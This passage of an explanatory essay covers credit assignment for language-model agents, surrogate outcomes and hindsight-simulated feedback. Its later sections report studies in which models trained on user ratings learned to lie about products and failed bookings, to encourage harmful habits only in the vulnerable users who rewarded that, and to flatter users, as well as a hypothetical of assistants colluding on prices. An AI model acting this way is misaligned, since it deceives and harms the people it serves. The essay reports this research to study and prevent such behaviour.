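A widely used method for training language-model agents, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes no attempt to solve it. The agent tries the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the final score of each attempt with the group's average:

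$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the agent's actions in that attempt. If one of four attempts scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful attempt gets about +1.7 and the failures get about −0.6 each. Every action in an attempt receives the same number. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that in a failed attempt, one wrong tool call on turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

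Such errors average out over enough attempts, because a good action appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But the number of attempts needed can grow quickly with the length of the episode. In a simple model, each of $T$ steps adds an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the return, so the return has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{T}$, while the effect of any one action stays the same size. By the formula above, finding that effect takes a number of episodes proportional to $T$. Zhang warns that length alone doesn't determine the noise in real training, which also depends on how the actions vary together, which average the algorithm subtracts, and which episodes the agent happens to produce.

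The umbrella problem, a standard test of credit assignment, shows how severe this can be. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a 50-step version in which only the first action matters, like deciding in the morning whether to take an umbrella. In suitable units, the final reward is +1 if the choice was right and −1 if it was wrong. At every earlier step, the agent receives +6 or −4 at random. The sum of these random rewards has a standard deviation of about 35, while the right and wrong choices differ by only 2. An agent comparing total returns would need around 5,000 episodes of each choice to tell them apart reliably.

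Discounting reduces noise from the distant future, but it removes the signal as well. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. The bearing failure that costs 30 points in week twenty would count as about −0.001 when the assistant places the order. The earlier example, with $\gamma = 0.95$, kept 36 per cent because it had only one step a week. An assistant that acts more often looks less far ahead in calendar time, even with the same $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 would preserve 90 per cent of the penalty, but then nearly all the noise from the intervening 1,000 steps would count too. (Some researchers want agents to ignore distant outcomes for safety reasons, but an agent that does so can't learn to avoid the bearing failure.)

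Many algorithms also use a critic, a model that predicts the return from the agent's current situation. If the critic's prediction drops after an action, the algorithm can penalise the action immediately. But the critic has to learn these predictions from finished episodes, and the usual way of combining them with later rewards favours recent actions. In the actor-critic method that Ramesh and colleagues used for comparison, credit shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each step, on top of any discount. A prediction error 40 steps after an action then has a direct weight of about 0.0001. Information can still reach earlier actions as the critic improves, but only over many episodes.

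### Working backwards from the outcome

Reward redistribution keeps the total score but moves parts of it to the steps that seem responsible. In RUDDER, a method from 2019, a model learns to predict an episode's final return from the steps so far. Each step that changes the prediction receives the difference as its reward. If the predicted result for the firm falls from 50 to 20 when the assistant orders the cheap bearings, that order receives −30 straight away. The model needs enough finished episodes to learn the connection between such orders and later failures.

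Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and measures how much more or less likely it makes each earlier action. Suppose the assistant chooses the cheap bearings half the time, and 10 per cent of orders lead to a failure. If the cheap bearings account for 80 per cent of the failures, their ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the ratio for the usual ones is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Each failure, with its penalty of 30, then counts as −48 against choosing the cheap bearings and −12 against choosing the usual ones. Averaged over all orders, these come to −4.8 and −1.2, the expected penalties for the two bearings' failure rates of 16 and 4 per cent. A choice unrelated to failures, such as which printer paper to buy, has a ratio of 1 for every option, so a failure doesn't change which paper the assistant prefers.

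Ramesh and colleagues write the general rule as

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \geq 0} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, R_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R_{t+k}\right]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$, and $h_k$ is the probability that the agent had chosen $a$, judging by the reward it received $k$ steps later. A second model, the hindsight model, learns to estimate $h_k$.

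An earlier method, COCOA, applied these ratios only to later rewards and credited each immediate reward entirely to the action the agent had just taken. In the umbrella problem, this means the random rewards add noise to the training signal again. The new method, R-HCA, applies the ratios to immediate rewards as well. With a perfect hindsight model, this change provably never increases the noise in one-step problems, or in longer ones where the only reward comes at the end. In a one-step test with two actions, it reduced the variance of the signal from 5.99 to 0.11. When rewards arrive throughout an episode, COCOA's signal can be less noisy.

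They then tested R-HCA with a hindsight model that had to learn alongside the agent. R-HCA solved the umbrella problem faster than COCOA, actor-critic methods and a version of hindsight based on later situations instead of rewards. In a second test, a fruit falls down a grid of 40 rows and the agent moves a paddle to catch it, for a reward of +1 or −1. They varied the delay by freezing the paddle after a chosen number of moves, and varied the noise separately by adding random rewards along the way. With strong noise and a paddle that froze after four moves, the actor-critic method failed almost completely while R-HCA did well. With weak noise, the actor-critic method was best for nearly every length of delay.

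R-HCA also did worse where useful feedback came quickly. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent gets continual rewards for landing a spacecraft gently and upright, all the hindsight methods did much worse than the actor-critic method. The researchers suspect that the hindsight model failed to identify which action had caused a reward that depended on speed, tilt and leg contact together. A firm's profits depend on many more factors. The hindsight model also has to be relearned as the policy changes, and this takes many outcomes. The catching experiments ran for a million steps, or about 25,000 finished games.

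### Sparse rewards in language-model agents

Language-model agents now face the same problem on longer tasks. Zhang reports that tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a simulated household, take 5 to 20 turns, while repairing software takes 20 to over 100. One reported setup for software repair averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments).

On long tasks, an agent may also succeed too rarely to learn much. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude models and found that performance fell sharply as tasks got longer. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for its group, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. If an agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts will contain no success.

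*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that researchers mostly respond by constructing scores for individual steps. People can supply these scores, but it takes a lot of work. A well-known experiment on mathematical reasoning used 800,000 human judgements of single steps. People who score a step when it happens also can't see its delayed effects. Most newer methods therefore derive the step scores from the final outcome.

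In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Tan, Yang and colleagues used the language model itself as the hindsight model. After a successful attempt, the model receives a description of the result and calculates how likely each of the agent's actions was, given that result. Actions that score above the attempt's average get extra credit on top of the usual GRPO signal. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from 66.1 to 73.8 per cent in WebShop and from 77.6 to 91.4 per cent in ALFWorld. *GraphHCA* (2026) avoids the language model's extra calculation by using the fact that the hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after an action divided by the chance before it. For example, an action that raises the chance from 40 to 60 per cent gets a ratio of 1.5.

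In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent writes summaries during a long task and cites the turns it considers critical. Training compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts, then strengthens the signal for those turns. The method outperformed the strongest alternatives tested on difficult search and research tasks.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that more detailed credit can make training unstable when an agent tries an action only once or twice and happens to succeed. If only one of eight attempts includes an unusual action and that attempt succeeds, the action's estimated success rate is 100 per cent. The paper's method pulls such estimates towards the average until there is more evidence. Compared with an earlier step-level method, this raised the success rate of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by 5.2 percentage points in ALFWorld and 7.3 in WebShop.

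Sometimes the records can't show whether an action helped. Zhang proves this with a hidden variable, and something similar could happen at the trailer firm. Suppose busy and quiet days are equally common, the assistant phones the supplier on busy days and emails on quiet ones, and every order arrives. The log doesn't record which days were busy. Perhaps calls always work and emails go unread on busy days, so phoning is better on average. Or perhaps emails always work and nobody answers the phone on quiet days, so phoning is worse. Both explanations fit the log, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

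An experimenter could compare two actions by trying one, restoring the original situation, and trying the other. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in their outcomes if everything else follows the same rules. This is practical in a simulated shop, but no one can restore a real supplier to an earlier state.

### Predicting the outcome from early signs

Better credit assignment reduces the number of outcomes an agent needs, but each outcome still takes as long to arrive. To shorten the wait, researchers use surrogate outcomes, which are early measurements that predict the later result. Cancer trials, for example, often measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe.

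Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They use two sets of data. An experiment shows how a treatment affects the early measurements, and older records show how those measurements relate to the final outcome. The surrogate index is the average final outcome for people with given early measurements $s$ and background characteristics $x$:

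$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

The treatment's effect on this index equals its effect on the final outcome $Y$ if three conditions hold:

1. Once background characteristics are taken into account, who received the treatment in the experiment is as good as random.
2. The treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measurements. Given $s$ and $x$, knowing who was treated wouldn't improve the prediction.
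3. The early measurements predict the final outcome equally well in the older records and in the experiment.

The researchers tested the method on a job training programme in California with nine years of results. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment. Data from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the long-term effect on employment in Riverside. The estimate's standard error was 35 per cent smaller than that of an estimate based on the full nine years, because the predictions leave out chance variation in later employment.

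The second condition fails if a treatment has an effect that bypasses the early measurements. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise pupils' later earnings by improving skills that tests don't measure. The bearings could have a harmful effect that early measurements miss. Suppose the owner uses complaints in the first month as a surrogate, and past records show that each complaint goes with a loss of 2 points over two years. The cheap supplier's bearings run smoothly at first and bring five fewer complaints, so the index predicts a gain of 10 points. If the bearings then fail in week twenty, with no warning in the first-month complaints, and this lowers the score by 30 points, the true effect is a loss of 20.

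The owner also can't check the condition with these two datasets, because the experiment has no final outcomes yet and the older records don't include the new supplier. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several studies. Someone has to wait for the real outcome in each of those studies, but later researchers can then use the surrogates without waiting.

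Surrogates can also mislead when something unobserved affects both the early measurement and the outcome. People with more free time use a website more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year. A change that raises this week's use won't give anyone more free time, so predictions based on past records exaggerate its long-term benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how the predicted effect can even be in the wrong direction, when a change raises engagement now but lowers the number of people who stay.

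Such reversals seem uncommon on online platforms. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. The exceptions tend to involve content quality. When Facebook stopped filtering clickbait and low-quality advertising pages for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months. Participants in the workshop warned that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies rarely run long experiments.

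A policy can also be trained on a surrogate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested this on customer data, with 18-month revenue as the goal. After the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates of the treatment's effect that were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months didn't detectably beat the company's existing policy. So the choice of surrogate mattered, even though all the candidates used early data.

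A surrogate is harder to rely on for an AI agent than for a job training programme. The programme ends, but an agent's policy keeps acting after the early measurement, so later actions can affect the outcome without having affected the measurement. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change to a digital service breaks the second condition in this way. The assistant could buy good bearings throughout the first month and bad ones afterwards.

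Like any other proxy, a surrogate can also become misleading once it is a target for training or for a product team. One workshop participant described a team that might notice that people who use a service on day 7 often still use it on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Use on day 7 would go up without the loyalty that used to explain it. A developer can recheck a surrogate against real long-term outcomes whenever the policy changes substantially, but each check requires the long wait that the surrogate was meant to avoid.

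## What do models learn when they are rated before the outcome is known?

Most developers have users or paid raters judge a chatbot's advice before the outcome is known, usually as soon as the conversation ends, so the rating is partly a forecast. For example, a customer who orders a television on a chatbot's recommendation rates the advice before switching the television on. The rating depends on how good the customer expects the television to be, and much of that expectation comes from the chatbot.

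*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a study by Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton University, tests what happens to a model trained on ratings given before the outcome is known. As a remedy, it also tests showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback, which avoids the long wait for real outcomes. The first version appeared in 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published the final version in July 2026.

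### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let $s$ be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the user doesn't know, such as the television's resolution. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind, which determines what they do next. $U(s, z)$ is the utility that follows on average, added up over later steps like a return. The foresight value is the utility the user expects:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

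Here $b$ is the user's belief about the state of the world. The hindsight value replaces this belief with the probabilities $P$ that a simulator assigns to each state:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

The chatbot's words affect $z$ in both formulas because they influence what the customer buys. In the first formula, they also affect the probabilities. The chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value either by leading the customer to a better purchase or by making the customer expect more from a bad one.

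In one of the study's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. If the chatbot honestly says so, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. Suppose the chatbot instead claims that two of them have 8K, and the customer is 90 per cent sure of this. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value of buying one of the two is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The hindsight value is −1 if the simulator is given the true resolution. Training therefore favours the lie over the truth when it uses foresight values, but not when it uses hindsight values.

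### A shop with hidden product features

To measure the effect, the researchers built a simulated online shop with ten kinds of product. In each conversation, the customer buys one of three items or nothing. Every item has a price and eight features, such as resolution or battery life. The customer has to ask about these details, while the chatbot sees them all, though some are marked as unspecified. The customer has one absolute requirement and in some versions also prefers a low price.

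The utility of a conversation depends on the purchase:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the item fails the requirement} \\ p_{\min} / p_{\text{paid}} & \text{if the item meets it} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_{\text{paid}}$ is the price of the chosen item and $p_{\min}$ is the price of the cheapest item that meets the requirement. A customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable item was available for $1,000 gets a utility of 0.8.

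The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shop assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcome. It also judged the service by reading conversations with two shops' chatbots and choosing the better one. The researchers collected 11,000 of these preferences for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the trained models on another 1,200 cases.

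The study compared three kinds of feedback. With immediate feedback, the judge knew only the conversation and the customer's decision. With partial hindsight, it also learned whether the purchased item met the customer's requirement. With oracle hindsight, it learned the full facts.

Training on immediate feedback earned the chatbot high ratings but made it harmful to customers. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its average utility fell to −0.71. A chatbot that persuaded every customer to buy nothing would have had a utility of 0. Training on the same kind of feedback with direct preference optimisation did less damage, with a utility of −0.51. Partial hindsight raised utility to 0.18 with either algorithm. The pattern was similar for chatbots that recommended restaurants or online courses.

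The dishonesty also spread slightly beyond shopping. On a test of recognising made-up answers to questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57 per cent before training, 50 per cent after shop training with immediate feedback and 58 per cent after shop training with hindsight.

### What real shoppers thought before and after

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each one a shopping task. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about features or prices, received replies the models had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Finally, everyone rated the service again, and the buyers decided whether to keep the item or return it. The researchers counted a return as regret.

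| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows why the problem is hard to notice. A difference of 0.05 between two groups of about 100 people could easily be due to chance. A developer who only collected ratings at the end of the conversation would therefore conclude that the chatbots were equally good, even though one of them led nearly two thirds of its buyers to a purchase they wanted to return.

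For the chatbot trained with hindsight, people who gave higher ratings before learning the outcome also tended to get higher utility, but the study found no significant relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. If a chatbot describes its products honestly, customers can forecast fairly well whether they will be satisfied, so their ratings are informative. A developer who finds the ratings reliable for an honest model could still make them unreliable by training on them.

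### How accurate does the simulation have to be?

*RLHS* argues that the simulator can help even if it is inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. If the simulator is a language model, for example, developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt.

Suppose a simulator reports the wrong outcome at random in a share $e$ of cases, and an evaluator gives +1 when the reported outcome shows that an item is suitable and −1 when it shows that the item is unsuitable. A suitable item then scores $1 - 2e$ on average, and an unsuitable one scores $-(1 - 2e)$. If the simulator is wrong 20 per cent of the time, these averages are 0.6 and −0.6. Suitable items still score higher, but the difference is smaller than with a perfect simulator, so training needs more comparisons. Calling an unsuitable television suitable doesn't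 change its average score of −0.6.

In an experiment that supports this, the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the much smaller model they were training as the assistant. After PPO training, utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

But real simulators also make systematic mistakes. Suppose the trailer firm's simulator has learned from records of ordinary wheel bearings and gives the cheap ones a 10 per cent chance of failing by week twenty, when they always fail by then. With the earlier values of +10 for the saving and −30 for the failure, and no discounting, the simulated return is +7 on average and the true return is −20. Training would teach the assistant to buy the cheap bearings even if it described them honestly. Independence stops the agent from improving a forecast by misleading someone, but the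 agent can still find actions that the simulator overrates.

It can also be hard to keep the simulated outcome independent of the model being rated. In the simulated shop, a table lists every feature of every product, so the facts don't have to come from the chatbot's conversation with the customer. No such table exists for next year's bearing failures, so a firm's simulator would have to rely on stock records, supplier reports and past orders. If the purchasing assistant writes some of those records, it can influence the simulated outcome. The evaluator also reads the conversation, so charm or a good excuse could still affect the rating.

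Partial hindsight also doesn't show the evaluator what would have happened with a different choice. The study describes a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The purchase passed the check, although its utility was only $770/950$, or 0.81. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper option, but outside a simulation people rarely find out how the alternatives would have turned out.

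### How far ahead the evaluator can see

The study also proves a result about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps beyond the conversation, the difference in return between two behaviours is within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1 - \gamma}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

of the difference over an unlimited future. Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. With weekly steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, twenty weeks of hindsight leave a possible error of 6.8 times the range of weekly rewards. After a hundred weeks, this falls to 0.11 times the range. The actual error could be much smaller, because the formula allows for every remaining week to go as badly as possible. But it does mean that seeing the first few weeks gives no guarantee about a policy whose costs could come later. The proof also says nothing about whether a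 simulation of those hundred weeks would be accurate.

The experiments did not test such long periods. Each conversation led to one decision, and the outcome was clear as soon as the customer checked the item. The participants had nothing to lose from a bad purchase, and half of them finished in less than five minutes. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with several stages, where one decision affects the next.

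All the training feedback came from a language model. As a check, the researchers asked 30 people to compare the two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are not many. A judge that agreed with the majority only 75 per cent of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of agreeing in all ten.

The utility formula also covers only the customer, and an owner who is content to pay suppliers late would give the same rating after seeing the outcome.

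### Training on users' own ratings

Before the hindsight study, researchers had found that models could learn to exploit the users who rate them. In an experiment now mainly of historical interest, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

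In another task, simulated users asked for support with a harmful habit, such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Its average behaviour looked normal, and its scores on public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language didn't change.

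Williams and colleagues tried two obvious safeguards, and both worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training set, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

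The experiment didn't show how common this would be in practice, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and never tested real ones. They argued that such feedback from a small minority of real users would be enough to cause the problem.

A few months later, OpenAI accidentally ran a much larger experiment. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

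According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from earlier that week, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

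The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. In a small user trial, OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even if user trials looked good.

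This evidence comes from a real product, but it relies on OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI didn't report a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The flattery was obvious to ordinary users within days. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable people, as models did in the 2024 experiment, which would have been much harder to notice.

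### Following users for weeks

Since then, several randomised trials have followed users over days or weeks to test whether the chatbot behaviour that people rate highly after a conversation is good for them later.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, talked about themselves and showed an interest in the user, while the others were cold and formal.

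In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagement on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had lost some of their appeal and people had got used to the cold ones. A developer who trained on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much users want relationship-seeking behaviour. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage.

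Attachment, however, grew. Users of the relationship-seeking versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness at the end of their conversations, and this difference increased over the month. They also expressed more interest in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues say that people can come to want something more while liking it less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to users' emotional or social health.

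Measuring satisfaction later may not solve the problem. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. If a company measures satisfaction by whether users come back, it could reward attachment that does nothing for them. To avoid this, it would have to ask about or observe the parts of users' lives it hopes to improve.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people in the United States that did ask about life outside the chat. Three groups discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. The chatbot agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group used no chatbot. After each session, users of the agreeable chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than users of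 the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful. By these ratings, the agreeable chatbot was clearly the best of the three.

Over the three weeks, however, the same people reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. They found no difference in how much time people spent with others, in intellectual humility or in how well people felt understood by other humans. The trial therefore gives some evidence of a hidden harm, but no sign that users were withdrawing from their friends and families.

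In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to previous conversations, another's had information from a questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. Several changes in how people saw the chatbot, including how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Researchers who follow only one version of a chatbot could easily mistake the effect of familiarity for an effect of its design.

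Measures of well-being can also conflict. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), people assigned to have personal conversations reported more loneliness but less emotional dependence on the chatbot than people who had open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) defines this dependence as distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. The comparison between conversation types adjusts for how long people used the chatbot, which could hide part of the effect if the type of conversation changes how long people talk. Even with a perfect comparison, a developer would still have to decide how much more loneliness to accept in exchange for less dependence.

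### Training for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose it for personal advice, while ordinary preference training would continue for tasks such as programming. Users could also choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them, and could overrule the assistant when they disagreed.

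The paper describes three possible training signals, listed here from least to most resource-intensive. The first scores each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The second trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out and uses its predictions to reward earlier replies. The third compares whole conversations by how much clarity or regret people report days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues suggest optional follow-up surveys, which would be used first for evaluation and then for training if they prove reliable.

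The trials support their main premise, that people's ratings of a conversation can differ from its later effects. But the researchers set the chatbots' behaviour through instructions or adjustments to the model. None of them trained a chatbot on users' later well-being, so the trials don't show whether doing so would make users better off.

Another difficulty is that the effects are small. The difference in social satisfaction between the agreeable and neutral chatbots was 0.2 standard deviations. By the formula in the previous section, detecting that difference with 80 per cent probability requires about 400 people in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users can find 800 volunteers, but it would learn only which of two chatbots did better on one question after three weeks. That is useful for deciding whether to release an update, but it is very little information for training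 a model with billions of parameters.

The signals that are easier to collect would provide much more data, but they are proxies. A model could learn to mention other people's perspectives in every reply without helping anyone understand them. Hindsight simulation could in principle replace the three-week wait, but the simulator would have to predict how advice will affect a particular person's friendships, which is much harder than looking up a television's resolution.

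Anderson and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that companies already train on engagement and immediate satisfaction, that these also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits them. This is a good reason to measure later outcomes, even imperfectly, but a weaker reason to train on those measurements before anyone has checked that they predict what they are supposed to.

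They also want users to choose the mode freely, because a company that decides what is good for people could impose its own values on them. But if users choose freely, a well-being mode might mainly attract those who already welcome criticism, while those who would benefit most from it stay with a chatbot that agrees with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent preferred to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

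## Why does satisfying each user fail to protect everyone else?

The trailer firm's owner can know that late payment hurts a supplier and still rate the assistant highly. Economists call the supplier's loss an external cost, because it falls on someone who had no part in the decision.

People can end up worse off even when each of them has an agent that does exactly what its user prefers. This can happen even though the supplier's assistant could look after the supplier, and every interest would be reflected in someone's ratings.

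### Ten firms and ten assistants

Suppose ten firms buy bearings from one factory, and each has a purchasing assistant that learns from its owner's ratings. For a rush order, the factory interrupts its production run, so that firm gets its bearings sooner and the other nine wait longer. A rush order is worth 3 points to the firm that places it and costs each of the others 0.5. An owner's result is

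$$u = 3a - 0.5k$$

where $a$ is 1 if the owner's own assistant places a rush order and 0 if it places an ordinary one, and $k$ is the number of other assistants that place rush orders.

A rush order improves the owner's result by 3 points, whatever the other firms do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each owner therefore prefers it to an ordinary order about 95 per cent of the time, and all ten assistants learn to place rush orders. Each firm gains 3 points from its own rush order but loses 4.5 because of the other nine, so it ends at −1.5. If all ten had placed ordinary orders, each firm would have ended at 0.

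Nothing in this game is hidden or delayed. An owner who waits for the outcome will be unhappy with −1.5, but if her assistant alone had placed an ordinary order, she would have ended at −4.5. Her rating is correct about which order is better for her. (Training many agents at once is also harder because each one keeps changing the conditions for the others, but here the result is bad even if training works perfectly.)

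The result also depends on the number of firms. With only five, if every firm placed rush orders, each would end up 1 point better off. With seven, they would break even, and with more than seven, they would all lose. A developer who tested the assistant with five firms would find every owner satisfied and miss the losses that occur in larger groups.

An owner who has some concern for other firms may still prefer a rush order. If she counts each point another firm loses as a loss of $w$ points to herself, the rush order is worth $3 - 4.5w$ to her, so she will prefer it if $w$ is below two thirds.

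### How aligned agents can fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that aligning each agent is not enough. It uses "aligned" in much the same narrow sense as the 2018 agenda on reward modelling. Even agents that are capable, aligned in this sense and very similar in their objectives can produce disastrous outcomes together, the report argues. It describes three kinds of failure.

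Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In one of the report's experiments, two GPT-3.5 models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on American driving rules and pulled right, while the other had been trained on Indian rules and pulled left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. A rater from either country would have approved of the model that followed that country's rules.

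In the report, "conflict" means that agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. The ten firms are in this position at −1.5. A more everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which leaves the other restaurants with empty tables.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others who depend on those agents competing. If the ten assistants also set trailer prices and learned to keep them high, all ten owners would be pleased, but their customers would pay more.

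Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. But they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents would be better at acting on the incentives that lead to both.

The argument establishes that satisfying every user can lead to a bad outcome. Whether it usually does depends on what else influences those users.

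### When other people's costs do count

People have long used laws, contracts and reputations to manage conflicting interests. When these work well, a user whose AI assistant harms others also suffers consequences, and so gives the assistant lower ratings, which discourage the harm.

Suppose the law makes a firm compensate other firms for the delays it causes. A rush order now brings 3 points and costs 4.5 in damages, so the owner rates it below an ordinary order. If the other firms can trace a delay to its cause only with probability $p$, the expected damages are $4.5p$, which deters the owner only if $p$ is above two thirds. A fine larger than the harm could make up for poor detection.

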